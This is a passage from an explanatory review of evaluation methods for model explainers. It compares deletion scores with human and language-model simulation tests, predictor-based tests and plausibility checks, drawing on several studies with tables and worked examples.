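| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Sliding window | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

GradCAM helped most with the huskies and wolves, where its coarse heatmaps were probably enough to show that the classifier was using the snow. It helped least with the ImageNet photographs, where no explainer helped. Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful explainer overall, although GradCAM's average in the table is slightly higher.

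They found that none of the faithfulness measures predicted whether or when an explainer would help people. Measures of how complex a heatmap was, or how hard it was to see which feature it pointed to, predicted failures better. They attribute this to a trade-off between faithfulness and ease of understanding. A list of all the classifier's parameters would be perfectly faithful but unusable, while a simple explanation may be easy to understand but misleading.

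Overlap with human marks did no better in an earlier study they cite, where it did not track how much explanations helped people make decisions. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reported that its authors knew of no automated measure shown to correlate with a human measure of explanation quality.

The comparison covers six explainers on image tasks with two possible answers, so it could have missed a weak relationship. It is still the most direct evidence on the question, and it does not support using deletion scores to choose the explainer that people will learn most from.

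### Feature weights put into words

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a language model, GPT-5-mini, in place of a human reader. They explained three smaller models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini saw a question, the smaller model's answer and an explanation, then predicted the smaller model's answer to another question about the same passage. Across 1,204 pairs of questions, they measured how much the explanation increased the share of exactly correct predictions.

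Some explanations came from MExGen, an explainer that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. A fixed template turned its results into a sentence identifying the part of the passage the model mainly relied on. Others were rationales the models wrote, either after answering or as step-by-step reasoning before answering. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
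| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-ranked word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Top-ranked sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top-ranked sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top-ranked evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Hong and Roth did not calculate deletion scores either, so their results neither confirm nor contradict such scores. But the same explainer chose the top word and the top sentence by the same principle, and only the sentence helped. Adding the top word to the sentence reduced the gain. A deletion score measures whether a ranking is right for the units the tester chose, not whether those units mean anything to a reader.

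Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the gain therefore came from help with the questions themselves, so a large gain does not show that the reasoning describes well how the model reasoned. In one example, the reasoning stated that the passage did not mention the office that the follow-up question asked about, which nearly gave away the answer.

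Hong and Roth also trained small models to imitate each question-answering model, with and without its explanations. Step-by-step reasoning helped in this test too. For the feature weights, the results correlated weakly or negatively with GPT-5-mini's, so the gain from the top-ranked sentence may depend on the type of reader.

### Turning an explanation into a predictor

Selbæk and Hammer remove the reader altogether and build a predictor out of the explanation. For each feature, they plot its weight against its value over many training rows and draw a curve through the averages. To predict the model's output for a new row, they read one number off each curve and add these to the model's average output:

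g(x) = average output + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ).

For the model 3a + b, where a averages 0 and b averages 5, the average output is 5. SHAP's weights lie on the curves 3a and b − 5. For a new row with a = 2 and b = 4, the predictor adds the weights from these curves to the average output and gets 5 + 6 − 1 = 10, which matches the model's output. A ranking of the two features would not be enough to calculate this.

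The score is R², which is 1 if the predictor reproduces the model perfectly on new rows and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, SHAP scored 0.798 and LIME 0.540. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, SHAP's score fell to −0.416, so the score depends on what the explanation contains.

Part of LIME's low score came from the size of its weights. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled each curve to fit the model, LIME's score rose to 0.762, while SHAP's rose less, to 0.823.

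The closest they came to a deletion curve was faithfulness correlation, which compares the weights with the effect of replacing features. For the same model and data, the two measures' rankings of the four explanation methods had an average rank correlation of 0.452. The measures agree to some extent, but they would often lead to different choices of method.

Testing explanations by building a predictor from them can also mislead. Another way to predict a new row is to add up the SHAP weights of each nearby training row and average the totals. But a row's SHAP weights always add up to the model's output minus its average output, so this method in effect averages the model's outputs for the nearby rows. Invented weights with the same totals would get the same score.

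The test does not involve human readers, so it does not measure whether anyone would understand the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer note that an explanation that spreads its information over forty features could score well but be useless in practice. Their predictor also adds up the separate effects of features, so explaining how the features interact does not improve the score.

### Checking a deletion-type score against human marks

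Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, study a score that combines both orders of deletion. At each share k, they measure the model's accuracy after removing the k% of features with the lowest weights, and again after removing all the others instead:

EPC(k) = (k/100) · (accuracy without the lowest k% − accuracy without the rest) / original accuracy.

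Suppose a model is 95% accurate with all its features, 90% accurate without the lowest-weighted 80%, and 50% accurate without the top 20%. EPC(80) is then 0.8 × 0.40/0.95, or 0.34. It would be 0.8 if the first removal left accuracy unchanged and the second reduced it to zero. The EPC score summarises the whole curve and is 1 if every value on it reaches its ideal.

They first compared the score with AFINN, a list of English words that people have rated from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). They explained a network trained on film reviews and checked whether the words that often had the highest or lowest weights were positive or negative in AFINN. Integrated gradients had the highest EPC score (0.92) and the highest correlation with AFINN (0.65). Gradient × input scored 0.80 and 0.61, and LRP 0.79 and 0.58. Both measures rank the explainers in the same order, but three explainers are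 too few to show much. The word that integrated gradients most consistently ranked highly was "7", probably because reviewers gave films 7 out of 10. AFINN gives "7" no sentiment, so ranking it highly counts against an explainer, even though the network may well use it.

For photographs, they measured how many of the top 1% of pixels fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object.

| Explainer | EPC score, pixels set to zero | EPC score, pixels blurred | Share of top pixels in the box |
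| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, one step | −0.05 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| LRP | −0.02 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Gradient × input | −0.05 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| GradCAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

When pixels are blurred, the EPC score and the boxes rank the explainers in nearly the same order. When pixels are set to zero, GradCAM has the best EPC score even though it has the fewest top pixels in the box. Oliva and Lago-Fernández argue that zeros create unnatural edges, which is a good reason to prefer blurring, but their validation supports only the blurring version of the score.

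The boxes are also an unreliable guide to what the network uses. In a photograph of a parachutist, GradCAM's top pixels were all in the blue sky outside the box, but the network was 96% confident when it received only those pixels. In a photograph of a building, 91% of GradCAM's top pixels were inside the box, but the network's confidence fell to 4%.

Although the title includes "human-centered", nobody in these experiments used an explanation to predict the model's behavior. The comparisons with word ratings and boxes measure plausibility. GradCAM had the lowest EPC score with blurring, but it was the most useful explainer in Colin and colleagues' test with images of huskies and wolves. The networks and images differed, so this only hints that the two kinds of test can disagree.

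### Readers that do not need the explanation

Simulation tests also have problems. People are expensive to recruit and may forget what they learned from the examples, as some of Hase and Bansal's students reported. The altered reviews in that study often contained wording that no real reviewer would use. Language models cost less to use than people, but in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found two ways the models can get good scores without using the explanation properly.

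A reader can try to predict a classifier's output by solving the task directly. In one study, the readers were four language models with up to 15 billion parameters, which had to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had misclassified half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, the readers scored above 0.7 after seeing only a task description and the class names, without examples or explanations, so they must have been making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. On one set of film reviews, the readers gave the correct label more than 90% of the time under this prompt but matched the classifier only about half the time.

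Explanations did little to improve the readers' scores. Descriptions of the concepts inside the classifier generally raised the scores of three of the four readers by 1 to 3 points. Word weights helped only one reader significantly, and the fourth reader did worse with them. LIME ranked first among ten ways of calculating word weights, but its average lead over the others was only 0.001 to 0.004, and none of the differences between methods was significant. This test therefore could not have confirmed or contradicted a deletion test's ranking of the methods. Explicitly telling the readers to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

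An earlier remedy was to hide the class names, so that the reader predicts "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". Poché and colleagues show that the explanation can then reveal what the hidden names stand for. They built an empty explanation that only names the class, for example by linking "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon". When the names were hidden, it beat the best other method by an average of 0.022. It was only 0.002 better than no explanation when the names were visible. They recommend including an empty explanation in every such test, using several readers, and choosing more texts that the classifier gets wrong.

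The models that read the explanations were fairly small and did not reason step by step, so stronger models might use explanations better. Stronger models might also be better at solving the task without them.

It is also unclear how well a language model stands in for a person. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposed a score that corrects for explanations that give away the answer, and compared model readers with human ones. The rank correlation between the two was 0.53 for whether an explanation gave away the answer, but only 0.29 for the corrected score on individual examples.

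### What a user learns from a high deletion score

On this evidence, a high deletion score means that the model's output falls quickly when the top-ranked features are removed in the way the tester removed them. This helps someone who wants to know where a model is sensitive, such as a developer checking whether it relies on a copyright tag. A high score does not show that users can predict how the model will respond to a different change, that the sizes of the weights are right, or that the highlighted features will make sense to users.

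Simulation tests are often too noisy to distinguish one explainer from another, so their failure to confirm deletion scores does not prove that the scores are wrong. But anyone choosing an explainer to help people predict a model's behavior should test it with those people, include cases the model gets wrong, and compare the results with those of a group that gets no explanation.
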